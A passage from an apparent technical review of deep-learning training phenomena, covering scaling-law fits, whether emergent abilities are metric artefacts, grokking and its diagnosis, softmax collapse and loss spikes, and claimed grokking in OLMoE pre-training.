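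A good fit is more convincing if other formulas fit worse. Barkeshli and colleagues compared the power law with an exponential that also levels off and has the same number of constants, a + be^(−cx). On the random-walk data, the exponential's average squared error was about 7 times the power law's when they varied model size and 24 times when they varied the amount of data.

Another alternative is a broken power law, in which the exponent changes partway along the curve. It has more constants, so it will nearly always fit the existing points better, and a fair comparison has to penalise the extra constants or use new data. Michaud and colleagues left the largest Pythia model out when they measured the exponent, because it didn't fit the trend of the six smaller ones. With only one such point, we can't tell whether the power law breaks there or something went wrong in that run.

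The most demanding test is to fit the formula to small training runs, predict the results of much larger runs, and then carry those out. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) shows why a close fit isn't enough. It fits two formulas to the same 117 results from models trained on computer code. The standard formula has an average error of 1.03% and an irreducible loss of about 0.22. A more flexible formula, Farseer, has an average error of 0.82% and an irreducible loss of zero.

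The standard formula and Farseer, once fitted, both give a loss of 0.31 for a model with a billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens. For a model with a trillion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens, the standard formula gives 0.23 and Farseer gives 0.07.

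## When is a sudden jump produced by the metric or the training recipe?

A graph can jump because the network changed, because of how the experimenter scored its outputs, or because of unusual training settings. Experimenters can check whether the metric caused the jump by scoring the same outputs another way, and whether the training recipe did by retraining with ordinary settings.

### All-or-nothing scoring

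Many tests count an answer as right only if every token is right. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right independently with probability q, it gets the whole answer right with probability q¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

From the first row to the last, accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter, but the exact-match score rises more than eightfold.

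*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that this effect explains many of the emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues and others had reported. The paper assumes that the loss per token falls smoothly as a power law in model size. A loss of L corresponds to a probability of e^(−L) for the right token, so the exact-match score for n tokens is e^(−nL). As L falls from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the score on ten-token answers rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, 14% and 37%.

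Small test sets make the jump look sharper. A model that gets half of its tokens right will get a ten-token answer entirely right about once in 1,024 attempts. On a test with 100 such questions, it has a 91% chance of scoring zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using the four GPT-3 models then available from OpenAI, which had 350 million to 175 billion weights. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose suddenly with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model had an exact-match score above chance, and scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as their mathematical model predicts.

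Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench and found that at most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence on any task. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92% appeared under exact match or under multiple-choice grading, which gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. Common metrics will naturally account for many of the jumps, so that share would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use these two metrics. The re-scoring of LaMDA is stronger evidence. On tasks where LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grading, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score.

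Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose by changing the metric. A family of small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs improved smoothly in squared error, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff. Requiring an image classifier to get several images right in a row had a similar effect.

Some reported jumps may also be due to chance, because there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family to search. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, or roughly 90,000 combinations. Schaeffer and colleagues put the total at about a million.

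### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities are artefacts, and they state that language models may have real ones. Several later results look like real emergent abilities.

Du and colleagues found a threshold on MMLU, and Zhao and colleagues found that their language models fell into two groups. Both results remained under continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, also concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps, while others persist as differences between random seeds.

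*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a different kind of counterexample, a retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric can't make a network with too few layers solve the task. The paper presents this as a very strong argument against the mirage explanation. The result shows that real size thresholds can exist, but not that GPT-3's arithmetic or LaMDA's multiple-choice results involved one.

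A smooth alternative metric also has to measure the ability in question. A model can often get the first digit of a sum by estimating, so a steady rise in the number of correct digits may partly reflect better estimates instead of better addition. For someone who needs the exact sum, an answer with four of five digits correct is still wrong, so a jump in exact-match accuracy is a real change in usefulness. But the jump alone doesn't show that anything changed abruptly inside the model.

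### Accuracy and loss in grokking

The same question applies to learning curves. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, analyse a case where the metric creates the jump. One linear model learns to reproduce the outputs of another from random inputs, using gradient descent without weight decay. A prediction counts as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance ε. If the average loss is L, then

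accuracy = erf(√(ε/(2L)))

where erf is the error function from statistics, which rises from 0 to 1.

| Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100ε | 8% |
| 10ε | 25% |
| ε | 68% |
| 0.1ε | 99.8% |

Late in training, the loss falls roughly exponentially, so each tenfold drop takes a similar amount of time. Most of the rise in accuracy comes as the loss falls below the threshold ε, although nothing special happens to the model at that point.

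Changing the tolerance ε changes when accuracy jumps. In one of their examples, the inputs have 1,000 dimensions, the training set has about 1,110 examples and the step size is 0.01. With ε = 0.001, their late-time formulas put 95% training accuracy at about step 2,400 and 95% test accuracy at about step 23,000. With ε = 0.0001, the formulas put them at about steps 7,700 and 39,000 for the same run.

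The test loss lags because the training inputs barely vary along some directions. Errors along those directions have little effect on the training loss, so gradient descent corrects them slowly. New inputs vary equally in every direction, so the same errors count fully in the test loss. For a very small tolerance, the delay grows without limit as the number of examples falls toward the number of dimensions, which is also where linear regression has its double descent peak.

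Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this linear model is an artefact of how they define accuracy, not a move from memorisation to understanding. Their definition does produce the sudden jump, but the test loss also takes much longer than the training loss to reach a given low value, so the lag does not depend on that definition. The linear model therefore groks in the same sense as ridge regression.

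The metric can't explain every sharp rise, since the test loss also dropped suddenly in Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition.

### Features and readout

The training recipe is harder to rule out than the metric, because a new recipe produces a different network. Chou and colleagues looked inside networks to distinguish delays in which the features improve from delays in which an unusual recipe damages them. They write a network as

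f(x) = Wφ(x)

The encoder φ converts an input into a list of features, and the readout W, the final layer, converts the features into scores for the possible answers. The model needs both good features and a good readout to answer well, so it can answer poorly even when its features are good.

Their main measure of the features is the critical dimension. They group the feature vectors by correct answer, project them onto a random lower-dimensional space, and check whether flat boundaries can still separate the groups. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions at which this works at least half the time. A lower value means the groups are easier to separate.

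An example with two clouds of points shows what this adds to ordinary accuracy. The clouds' centres are four units apart horizontally, and each cloud has a horizontal standard deviation of 1. The best vertical boundary classifies 97.7% of the points correctly, whatever their vertical spread. If the points are instead projected onto a diagonal line, the best cut on that line classifies 92% correctly when the vertical standard deviation is 1, but only 58% when it is 10. With the larger vertical spread, a readout could succeed in far fewer directions.

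Chou and colleagues found that the critical dimension fell gradually throughout training on addition mod 113, permutations of five objects, and sparse parity with three relevant bits out of 40. Between about 20% and 80% of the total fall on training data, and 5% to 50% on test data, came before test accuracy began its late rise. This contradicts a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which the features stay fixed until that rise begins.

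These percentages count from the start of training, so they include changes made while the network was still fitting its training set as well as progress during the delay. The lowest figure, a 5% improvement on test data, is also fairly close to what the strict account predicts.

Chou and colleagues measured how well similarities between feature vectors matched the correct answers, which indicates how much the features help the readout to learn. The match was much better on training data than on test data. This gap typically peaked around the time training accuracy reached 100% and shrank as the network generalised. It was much smaller in comparable networks that didn't grok. Chou and colleagues therefore describe grokking as a race in which the readout adapts to the training examples before the features are good enough for new ones.

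### Is an induced delay spurious?

They contrast these tasks with the handwritten digits experiment by Liu and colleagues, which they call spurious. The experiment multiplied the starting weights by more than four and trained on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. Before test accuracy began to rise, the critical dimension increased and a linear probe, a new readout trained on the frozen features, became less accurate. The features therefore got worse during the delay, whereas on the arithmetic and parity tasks they improved.

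When Chou and colleagues removed both unusual settings, the delay and the signs of damage disappeared. Because they changed the weights and the amount of data together, this comparison can't show how much each contributed. They also point out that the network ended at about 80% test accuracy, while a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, can reach nearly 98%. The 98% figure is typical for the full training set, so the shortage of images may explain part of the difference.

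In their double descent experiment, the features also got worse while test accuracy was falling. During the recovery, the features matched the noisy training labels better than the clean ones. Throughout the experiment, a linear probe did better on clean labels than the network's own readout. Without label noise, both the double descent and the warning signs disappeared. However, Nakkiran and colleagues found a peak across model sizes on CIFAR-100 with no added noise, so double descent doesn't always depend on added label noise.

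The delay was real, so "spurious" is a reasonable word only for its cause. The digit network fitted its training images early and did better on new images much later. Stopping training at the point of fitting would have produced a worse network, whatever had happened to its features.

An unusual recipe is also a poor test of whether grokking is genuine, because nearly all grokking experiments depend on one. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised without delay once the training set included 60% of the addition table. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) removed the delay by changing only how the numbers were encoded. They replaced the usual encoding, which gives each number its own input position, with a random string of 14 bits for each number. This made the examples harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy rose together. By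 the standard Chou and colleagues apply to the digits, modular addition would be suspect too.

The direction in which the features change is a better criterion. It distinguishes a network that is slowly learning something useful from one that is recovering from a bad start, even when their accuracy curves are the same.

The training recipe matters more when someone generalises from the experiment. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* argues that grokking beyond small algorithmic datasets has depended on greatly enlarged initial weights, and that attempts to find it in realistic settings have failed. Inducing delayed generalisation this way shows that it is possible under that recipe, but is weak evidence that it occurs in ordinarily trained networks.

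### When rounding stops a network from learning

The limited precision of computer arithmetic causes some late jumps and some failures to generalise. Networks usually convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Let m be the right answer's lead over all the other answers combined (its score minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of their scores). Then the right answer has probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)).

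A network that already gets every training example right can keep reducing its loss by multiplying all its scores by the same factor. If three possible answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.67. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises this to 0.99995 without changing which answer scores highest. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimisation, and found that it dominates the weight updates once a network has fitted its training set.

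Eventually, m becomes too large for the computer to calculate the loss accurately. At m = 17, e^(−m) is about 0.00000004, and adding it to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic gives exactly 1, so the calculated loss is zero and the right answer's score receives no further gradient. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) calculate that it begins when m exceeds about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic and only 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format.

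Prieto and colleagues trained a network on addition mod 113 without weight decay and counted the examples affected by collapse. With enough training data, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when collapse set in. Collapse came later with 64-bit arithmetic and earlier with 16-bit. With 40% of the addition table, it came before any progress on the test set, so the network seemed unable to grok. Artificially setting the right answer's gradient to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way, which supports their claim that the missing gradient is the cause.

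They then replaced softmax with StableMax, which grows linearly where softmax grows exponentially. Trained on 40% of the table, still without weight decay, the network grokked while its weight norm rose. But StableMax changes the loss as well as the rounding, so this result alone can't prove that rounding was the only obstacle.

In a separate experiment, Prieto and colleagues removed the part of each update that only scales up the scores, and the network generalised quickly, without a long period of overfitting. This suggests that scaling up the scores delays generalisation and, if it continues long enough, stops learning altogether.

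The fix by Barron and colleagues is a cleaner test of the rounding error, because it leaves the mathematical function unchanged and only avoids adding a tiny number to 1. They trained networks on a² + b² mod 97 without weight decay. With the standard calculation, test accuracy reached 61%, then fell to 23% when m hit the 32-bit limit around step 1,250. With the fix, accuracy kept rising smoothly to 85%.

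A network's reported failure to grok without weight decay may therefore be due to rounding error. According to Barron et al., Nanda et al. and Varma et al. reduced this risk by using 64-bit arithmetic.

### Slingshots and loss spikes

Rounding can also produce sudden improvements. In 2022, Thilak and colleagues described a "slingshot mechanism" in networks learning modular addition. After a network had memorised its training set, its training loss stayed near zero for long stretches, interrupted by sudden spikes that coincided with jumps in test accuracy.

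Barron and colleagues trace the spikes to softmax collapse combined with the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, plus a small constant. During collapse, most gradients nearly vanish, so the running average shrinks toward zero. Weight decay or the remaining gradients on wrong answers then pull a few examples back below the rounding limit, and their full gradients return. Adam divides these by the tiny average and takes a very large step, which makes the loss spike. The average then recovers, and the cycle starts again.

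The effect on test accuracy depends on the recipe:

| Setting | Effect of the spikes |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation before the output, no weight decay | Weights grow, which reduces the effective step size and can appear to help |
| Weight decay, addition mod 31 | Slower grokking, and final test accuracy of 94% instead of 100% |
| Neither, a² + b² mod 97 | Test accuracy falls from 61% to 23% |

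The first row may be an example of the hidden regulariser that Nanda and colleagues suspected in runs like the original division run, although Barron and colleagues did not repeat that run. The other rows show how a spike can be mistaken for grokking. If an instability lowers a network's test accuracy and the accuracy then recovers, the recovery looks like grokking to anyone who sees only that part of the curve. A spike in the training loss just before the recovery shows that an instability was the cause.

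A simple check is to raise the optimiser's small constant, here called ε. Barron and colleagues show that, with weight decay, m stops growing at about ln(1/ε). The usual ε of 10⁻⁸ gives 18.4, just above the 32-bit limit of 16.6, so the spikes occur. An ε of 10⁻⁷ gives 16.1, and the network settles without them. A late jump that disappears after this change probably came from the spikes.

Grokking doesn't require any of these effects. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) reports grokking in a model without slingshots, regularisation or rounding problems. Barron and colleagues' networks for addition mod 31 still grokked after the fix removed the spikes, and they did so sooner in all five runs.

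## Which measurements tell these phenomena apart?

The shape of a test curve can't identify a phenomenon, because grokking, abrupt learning and a badly chosen metric can all produce the same jump. Seven further questions narrow down the possibilities. You can usually answer the first three from records of finished runs, but the other four require new training runs.

### Seven questions, in order

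1. Is the horizontal axis training time or scale? If every point is a different network, the graph can't show grokking, abrupt learning or epoch-wise double descent, whatever its shape. If all the points come from one run, it can't show an emergent ability.

2. Had the network fitted a fixed training set before test performance rose? If it had, it wasn't on a plateau in training loss, which rules out abrupt learning. If its training loss was still high, it didn't grok. Early fitting is also compatible with double descent, so the earlier test error matters too. In double descent, the network did well on test data before it got worse.

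3. Does the jump survive a continuous metric and a linear time axis? If the loss improves steadily while accuracy jumps, the scoring made the change look sudden. If the jump appears only on a logarithmic axis, the axis did. Neither result rules out grokking, since ridge regression generalises late without any sudden change. Abrupt learning has to pass this test, because its plateau is in the loss.

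4. What happens with fresh data? There is nothing to memorise, so a grokking delay should disappear, and so should epoch-wise double descent. If a plateau in training loss remains, the task is one that the network learns abruptly anyway. An addition table has too few entries for this test, but five-digit addition has enough.

5. Do more data, more weight decay or smaller starting weights shorten the delay? In grokking, they usually do. Smaller starting weights are especially informative, because in the two-weight network they made the plateau longer. A delay that doesn't respond to weight decay could still be grokking. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, raised weight decay from 0 to 0.1 in a two-layer network trained with squared error, and the average step at which it generalised moved only from 12,700 to 13,400. With cross-entropy and a higher learning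 rate, going from 0.01 to 0.1 moved it from 10,100 to 2,300, and at 0.3 the network learned nothing.

6. Do runs with different random seeds agree? Grokking times vary between seeds, so disagreement doesn't count against grokking. It does count against a size threshold based on one run per size, because networks of the same size can split into successes and failures.

7. Does the change sharpen as the system grows? If it clearly doesn't, it isn't a strict phase transition. If it does, a crossover is still possible over a limited range of sizes. This is the most expensive question to answer. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) estimates how the chance of grokking depends on weight decay from 210 small runs. It also compares models with 0.82, 19 and 85 million weights, using ten seeds per setting, but describes its three values of weight decay as too few for a full finite-size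 test.

The table gives the expected results. A question mark means that the test can't decide.

| Phenomenon | Axis | Training set fitted first | Sudden in the loss | Fresh data | More data or weight decay, smaller starting weights | Seeds | Larger systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking | Time | Yes | ? | Delay disappears | Delay usually shrinks | ? | ? |
| Abrupt learning | Time | No | Yes | Plateau remains | Smaller starting weights may lengthen the plateau | ? | ? |
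| Epoch-wise double descent | Time | Around the peak in test error | ? | Peak disappears | ? | ? | ? |
| Emergent ability | Size | ? | Yes, unless the scoring caused the jump | ? | ? | May split into two groups | ? |
| Scaling law | Size, data or compute | ? | No | ? | ? | ? | Stays smooth |
| Strict phase transition | Control parameter | ? | ? | ? | ? | Differ most near the critical point | Sharpens toward a singularity |

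### One jump, two verdicts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network chooses between 100 possible answers and trains for 60,000 steps. Its test accuracy jumps at step 30,000. Here are two histories that could lie behind the same accuracy curve:

| Step | Test accuracy in both histories | History A: training loss | History A: test loss | History B: training and test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
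| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.001 | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| 28,000 | 3% | 0.001 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 30,000 | 50% | 0.001 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 32,000 | 98% | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The horizontal axis is time, so neither history shows an emergent ability. In history A, training accuracy passed 99% at step 800, so the network grokked, with a delay of about 29,200 steps. In history B, the training loss stayed near 4.6, the value for guessing among 100 answers, until shortly before the jump, so this is abrupt learning, with no grokking delay to measure.

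Test accuracy in history A was never good before the jump, so there was no first descent in the error rate. The test loss resembles double descent because it rises and then falls.

Measuring test loss instead shows that accuracy exaggerates the suddenness in history A, because the loss had already fallen from 11.0 to 7.0 by step 28,000. The axis also matters. The rise in accuracy from 3% to 98% takes up 7% of a linear axis but only about 1% of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, so it looks more than five times as steep on the logarithmic axis.

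New runs could then confirm the verdicts. Suppose that in history A, doubling the training set moves the jump to step 4,000, and that with fresh data both losses fall together at step 6,000. These results would show that the delay depended on the fixed training set, as it should in grokking. The drop at step 6,000 would suggest that the task also involves some abrupt learning. In history B, if fresh data leaves the curve unchanged and smaller starting weights move the drop to step 34,000, both results fit abrupt learning.

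If five seeds in each case jumped at different points between steps 24,000 and 41,000, we could use that spread to decide how precisely to state the timing, but neither verdict would change. We also couldn't base a claim about phase transitions on either history, because both involve a single system size.

A real run may fit neither label well. If training accuracy had stayed at 70% until step 29,000, for example, it would be better to publish both curves than to choose a label.

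### Internal measurements before, during and after the jump

Training and test curves show when a network's answers improve, but not what changed inside it. Internal measurements can reveal a change of mechanism while both curves are flat, as excluded loss did in Nanda and colleagues' network. To interpret these measurements, we need to know when they usually change relative to the jump in test performance.

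Mehendale and Chopra trained 30 one-layer transformers on 30% of the table for addition mod 97 and saved each network every 250 steps. All 30 had memorised their training set by step 250. They define the onset of grokking as the first step with at least 95% test accuracy. Twenty-nine networks reached it, between steps 6,500 and 21,000, and the other had not reached it when training ended at step 25,000.

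They repeated Nanda and colleagues' two progress measures and tracked two other quantities, both based on breaking a weight matrix down into separate directions, each with its own strength. The first is how many of the strongest directions the network needs to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values. The second is effective rank, an existing measure of how evenly the strength is spread over the directions. The last two rows of the table are about the input weights of the layer after attention.

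| Internal change | Average timing relative to the onset |
|---|---|
| Restricted loss is halfway through its fall | 1,966 steps before |
| Excluded loss is halfway through its rise | 1,026 steps before |
| Number of directions needed is halfway through its fall | 862 steps before |
| Effective rank falls fastest | 905 steps after |

Whether a measure leads or follows the jump in test accuracy depends partly on the accuracy threshold used to mark the jump's onset. Three thousand steps before reaching 95%, test accuracy already averaged 16%, so the first three changes mostly accompany the rise instead of preceding it. The drop in effective rank began before accuracy reached 50% in 25 of the 29 networks, but in 28 of them accuracy had already reached 10% when the drop began.

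A measure that rises early is useful as a warning only if it doesn't also rise in networks that fail to grok. One candidate measures how closely the weights resemble a single wave, since the finished algorithm uses cosines and sines. In one test on the embedding (the weights that encode the numbers), it gave a warning before grokking began in all 14 transformers that grokked, typically about 5,000 steps early, but it also gave a warning in all seven that memorised without grokking.

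Architecture also affects the timing. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026), which is separate from Truong and colleagues' work on the weight norm, measured how much of the total fall in the embedding's effective rank was complete when a network grokked. The share was 87% in a transformer without layer normalisation. Adding only layer normalisation reduced it to 25%. These figures come from few seeds, but they suggest that a lag found in one architecture may not apply to another.

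### Does falling rank cause grokking?

If sᵢ is direction i's share of a matrix's total strength, the effective rank is

exp(−Σᵢ sᵢ ln sᵢ)

Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one has 97% of the strength and the others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. Earlier studies had found that effective rank falls around the time a network groks, which led to proposals that a pressure toward low-rank solutions causes grokking.

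Memorisation also comes before the fall in rank, so the fall could follow from memorisation instead. Mehendale and Chopra could separate the two explanations because their transformers all memorised at about the same time but grokked at very different times. The steepest fall came about 900 steps after the onset, however late the onset was. Its timing varied by about 500 steps when measured from the onset and by more than 4,200 when measured from memorisation. They trained 15 of the 30 networks after settling on the measure, and the average gap between the onset and the steepest fall in those was similar, at 850 steps.

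This analysis excludes the first 4,000 steps, when weight decay shrinks the random starting weights to about 2% of their original size and lowers the effective rank whether or not the network will grok. After step 4,000, effective rank fell by about 60% in the networks that grokked and by 15–23% in the seven that didn't. Six of those seven had weaker weight decay, so only one can be compared directly with the networks that grokked.

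Timing doesn't establish causation, so they also capped the rank from the start of training. They wrote a weight matrix as a product AB with inner dimension r, so its rank could not exceed r. This factorization changes training even without a rank limit, so the proper comparison is with the same product at full rank, r = 128. Each cell in the table shows how many of five networks grokked and the average onset among those that did.

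| Limit on rank | Input weights of the layer after attention | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (no real limit) | 5 of 5, step 14,100 | 5 of 5, step 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5, step 14,350 | 1 of 5, step 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5, step 16,312 | 4 of 5, step 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5, step 16,417 | 0 of 5 |
| 8 | 1 of 5, step 12,500 | 0 of 5 |

Fifteen of the 20 networks with a capped embedding failed to grok, and tighter limits on the input weights generally made grokking later or less reliable. Most of these limits still allowed the solution, since the finished transformers needed only about 13 directions of the input weights and 8 of the embedding. This is evidence against low rank causing grokking, because imposing it early should then have helped.

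Oddly, four of five networks grokked when the embedding's rank was capped at 24, but only one did with a looser cap of 32, and five seeds are too few to explain the difference. The capped networks may also have been slow to grok rather than unable to. Even at full rank, writing the embedding as a product delayed the average onset of grokking to step 18,050. If the capped runs ended at step 25,000, like the main ones, that left little time for a further delay.

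The two-layer network shows most clearly why the full-rank comparison matters. It grokked at around step 12,500 with an ordinary weight matrix, 1,700 with a full-rank product and 4,100 with a product limited to rank 32. Low rank seems to make grokking three times as fast when the baseline is the ordinary matrix, but grokking takes about two and a half times as many steps with the low-rank product as with the full-rank one.

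Capping the rank shows what happens when rank is low too early, but not whether a network could grok if its rank stayed high. The five two-layer networks from question 5 trained with a weight decay of 0.1 all grokked, although their effective rank fell by only about 0.5% after the onset. Grokking therefore doesn't require a large fall in rank in that architecture. In the transformers, falling rank is a good sign that a network has grokked, but these experiments give no reason to think that it causes grokking.

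### How measurements go wrong

Sparse checkpoints can hide the order of events. In history A, a single checkpoint between steps 800 and 28,000 would have shown good training accuracy and poor test accuracy. With checkpoints only at the start and at step 50,000, the two histories would look identical. The interval between checkpoints also limits how precisely an onset can be timed. When Mehendale and Chopra logged their two-layer network with the full-rank product every 500 steps, they found an onset at step 2,000 in all three runs. When they logged every 50 steps, the average onset was step 1,667.

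Measuring the network's internals too early can also mislead. In a two-layer network, Truong found that the effective rank at the moment of grokking was typically three to five times its eventual value, because the embedding kept changing for tens of thousands of steps afterward. Measuring rank only at that moment would therefore overestimate the rank of the final solution.

The distinction between accuracy and loss also applies inside a network. In Mehendale and Chopra's two-layer network, the number of directions needed to preserve test accuracy fell from 110 to 65 after the onset, while the number needed to preserve the outputs stayed at about 122. The outputs favored the right answers by a wider margin, so they could change more before any answer changed, but the network hadn't become simpler.

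Choosing thresholds after seeing the results makes it easy to find a pattern by chance. Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of metric, baseline period and threshold as early detectors for the two-layer network. Only one gave early warning in all 15 runs without a false alarm in the five control networks, so they treat it as exploratory. Truong gives an example from his own work, in which the correlation between weight norm and compression time was 0.95 across five settings but only 0.29 across nine. The best protection is to fix the definitions first and test them on new seeds. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* also recommends preregistering such studies.

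Averages over seeds can make sudden changes look gradual. At step 10,000, test accuracy averaged 57% across the 14 grokking transformers in Mehendale and Chopra's first group, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, because some had already grokked and others had barely started. Aligning the runs by their onsets before averaging avoids this. Averaging onsets over only the successful runs can make a change to training look helpful even when most runs fail. With the input weights limited to rank 8, the average onset was step 12,500, earlier than at full rank, but only one of the five networks grokked. Using the median over all runs, with failures counted as later than the end of training, avoids this problem.

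A contaminated test set contains questions that also appear in the training data, which can hide a real delay or create a false one. If every test question in history A had been in the training set, test accuracy would have risen at step 800 and the delay would have been invisible. If test questions were added to the training data at step 29,000, test accuracy could jump late without any generalisation. Small tables can leak answers more subtly. Since a + b = b + a, a network trained on 30% of an addition table will have trained on the mirror image of about 30% of the held-out pairs, so it could score about 30% by learning only that order doesn't matter.

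A run that ends too soon can't show a late rise. The slowest of the 29 transformers grokked at step 21,000, only 4,000 steps before training ended, so it is more accurate to say that the others hadn't grokked by step 25,000 than that they never would. Three of them were at 9–13% test accuracy when they stopped, and their accuracy had been rising slowly. Extending a few failed runs to several times the latest observed onset would be a better test than adding more seeds with the same step limit. Longer runs can also show that generalisation doesn't last. Truong cites work by Prakash and Martin in which test accuracy eventually fell back to chance while training accuracy stayed perfect.

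## Have language models been shown to grok?

Small transformers have grokked after long training on a fixed set of facts. Nobody has yet shown that a large language model groks during ordinary pre-training.

### Why pre-training is a difficult case

Language models usually see most of their pre-training text about once and never fit it closely, so there is often no step from which to measure a grokking delay. Developers also train them to predict the next token but test them on other tasks, such as maths questions. If a model's answers improve late in training, it may simply have needed more text.

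Some passages and facts appear many times in web text, and a model could fit those closely. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues planted addition examples in OLMo's training text and showed that grokking can happen during pre-training. It is less clear whether grokking happens with text that nobody planted.

### The claim about OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, claim that grokking occurs during the pre-training of large language models. They studied OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. Each layer contains many small subnetworks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them to process each token. They used ten checkpoints, spaced about 120,000 steps apart, and 10,000 pre-training samples from each of four domains: maths, code, commonsense and organic chemistry.

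They counted a sample as memorised from the first checkpoint after which its loss stayed below a threshold ε and within 0.05 of its final value. They chose ε separately for each domain so that 20–25% of the samples would qualify before the last checkpoint. They counted a benchmark question as learned once the model answered it correctly and made at most one later mistake on it. Before testing each checkpoint, they briefly fine-tuned it to follow instructions.

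Finally, they grouped the samples by when the model memorised them and the questions by when it learned them, then paired groups with similar text. The conference version, *Grokking in Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2026), gives the delays for four pairs in maths:

| Samples memorised at step | Questions learned at step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
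| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

The comparison for the other domains is only qualitative. In maths and code, the model memorised many more samples before its benchmark scores rose than it did in commonsense and chemistry.

These delays don't meet the usual definition of grokking, mainly because the samples need not be memorised in the ordinary sense. In a robustness check on chemistry, Li and colleagues varied ε from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 1.5, the model typically gives the right token a 22% probability, and at a loss of 2.0, it gives 14%. A model that had memorised a passage would have a loss close to zero on it.

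By step 5,000, the model had gone through less than 1% of its training, so it had probably not yet trained on most of the samples it had supposedly memorised. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a sample's loss can settle before the model trains on it, and that earlier work might call this generalisation. The delay would then be between two kinds of generalisation, predicting new text and answering benchmark questions.

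The sharp jumps in their plots also follow from the grouping. If we group all the questions that a model starts to answer reliably at step 490,000, their average accuracy must jump around that step, even if the model's overall score rises gradually. The pairing also favours positive delays, because the four groups of samples are the earliest and most of the question groups they could be paired with come later. With nine groups on each side, random pairing would put the questions later in all four cases about 21% of the time. Comparing the real pairs with many random pairings would show whether text similarity matters.

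The checkpoints are also too far apart to measure short delays. The first delay in the table is one checkpoint interval, so the true delay could be anywhere from almost zero to about 125,000 steps.

Li and colleagues say that grokking across most of the data at once "cannot be found" in pre-training, and they call their finding local grokking. The evidence fits a simpler description, that a model learns different texts and skills at different times. A stronger test would track passages that the model has seen repeatedly and fitted almost perfectly, and measure its loss on held-out passages of the same kind.

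### What the routing measures add

Li and colleagues also looked for internal changes after the loss had settled. They recorded each sample's pathway, the list of experts that the routers chose in successive layers. Their first measure is the number of edits needed to turn one sample's pathway into another's. This distance tended to fall between samples from the same domain after they met the memorisation criterion, which means that similar texts came to share more experts. It did not fall consistently between maths and code samples, which suggests that the change was specific to related texts. The second measure, pathway consistency, compares a single sample's routing in neighbouring layers.

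Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy across the four domains, at −0.93 to −0.98 for pathway distance and 0.92 to 0.99 for consistency. The correlation for training loss was much weaker and more variable. Li and colleagues found similar patterns in a model with 55 million weights.

Each OLMoE correlation uses fewer than ten checkpoints from one training run. Any two quantities that change steadily during a run will correlate strongly, and the step number might correlate as strongly as the routing measures do. The mathematical argument doesn't settle the matter either, because it assumes that routing is fixed, whereas routing changes in the experiments. The routing measures could become useful progress measures, but they would need to predict differences between runs at the same step.

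### Learning to combine facts

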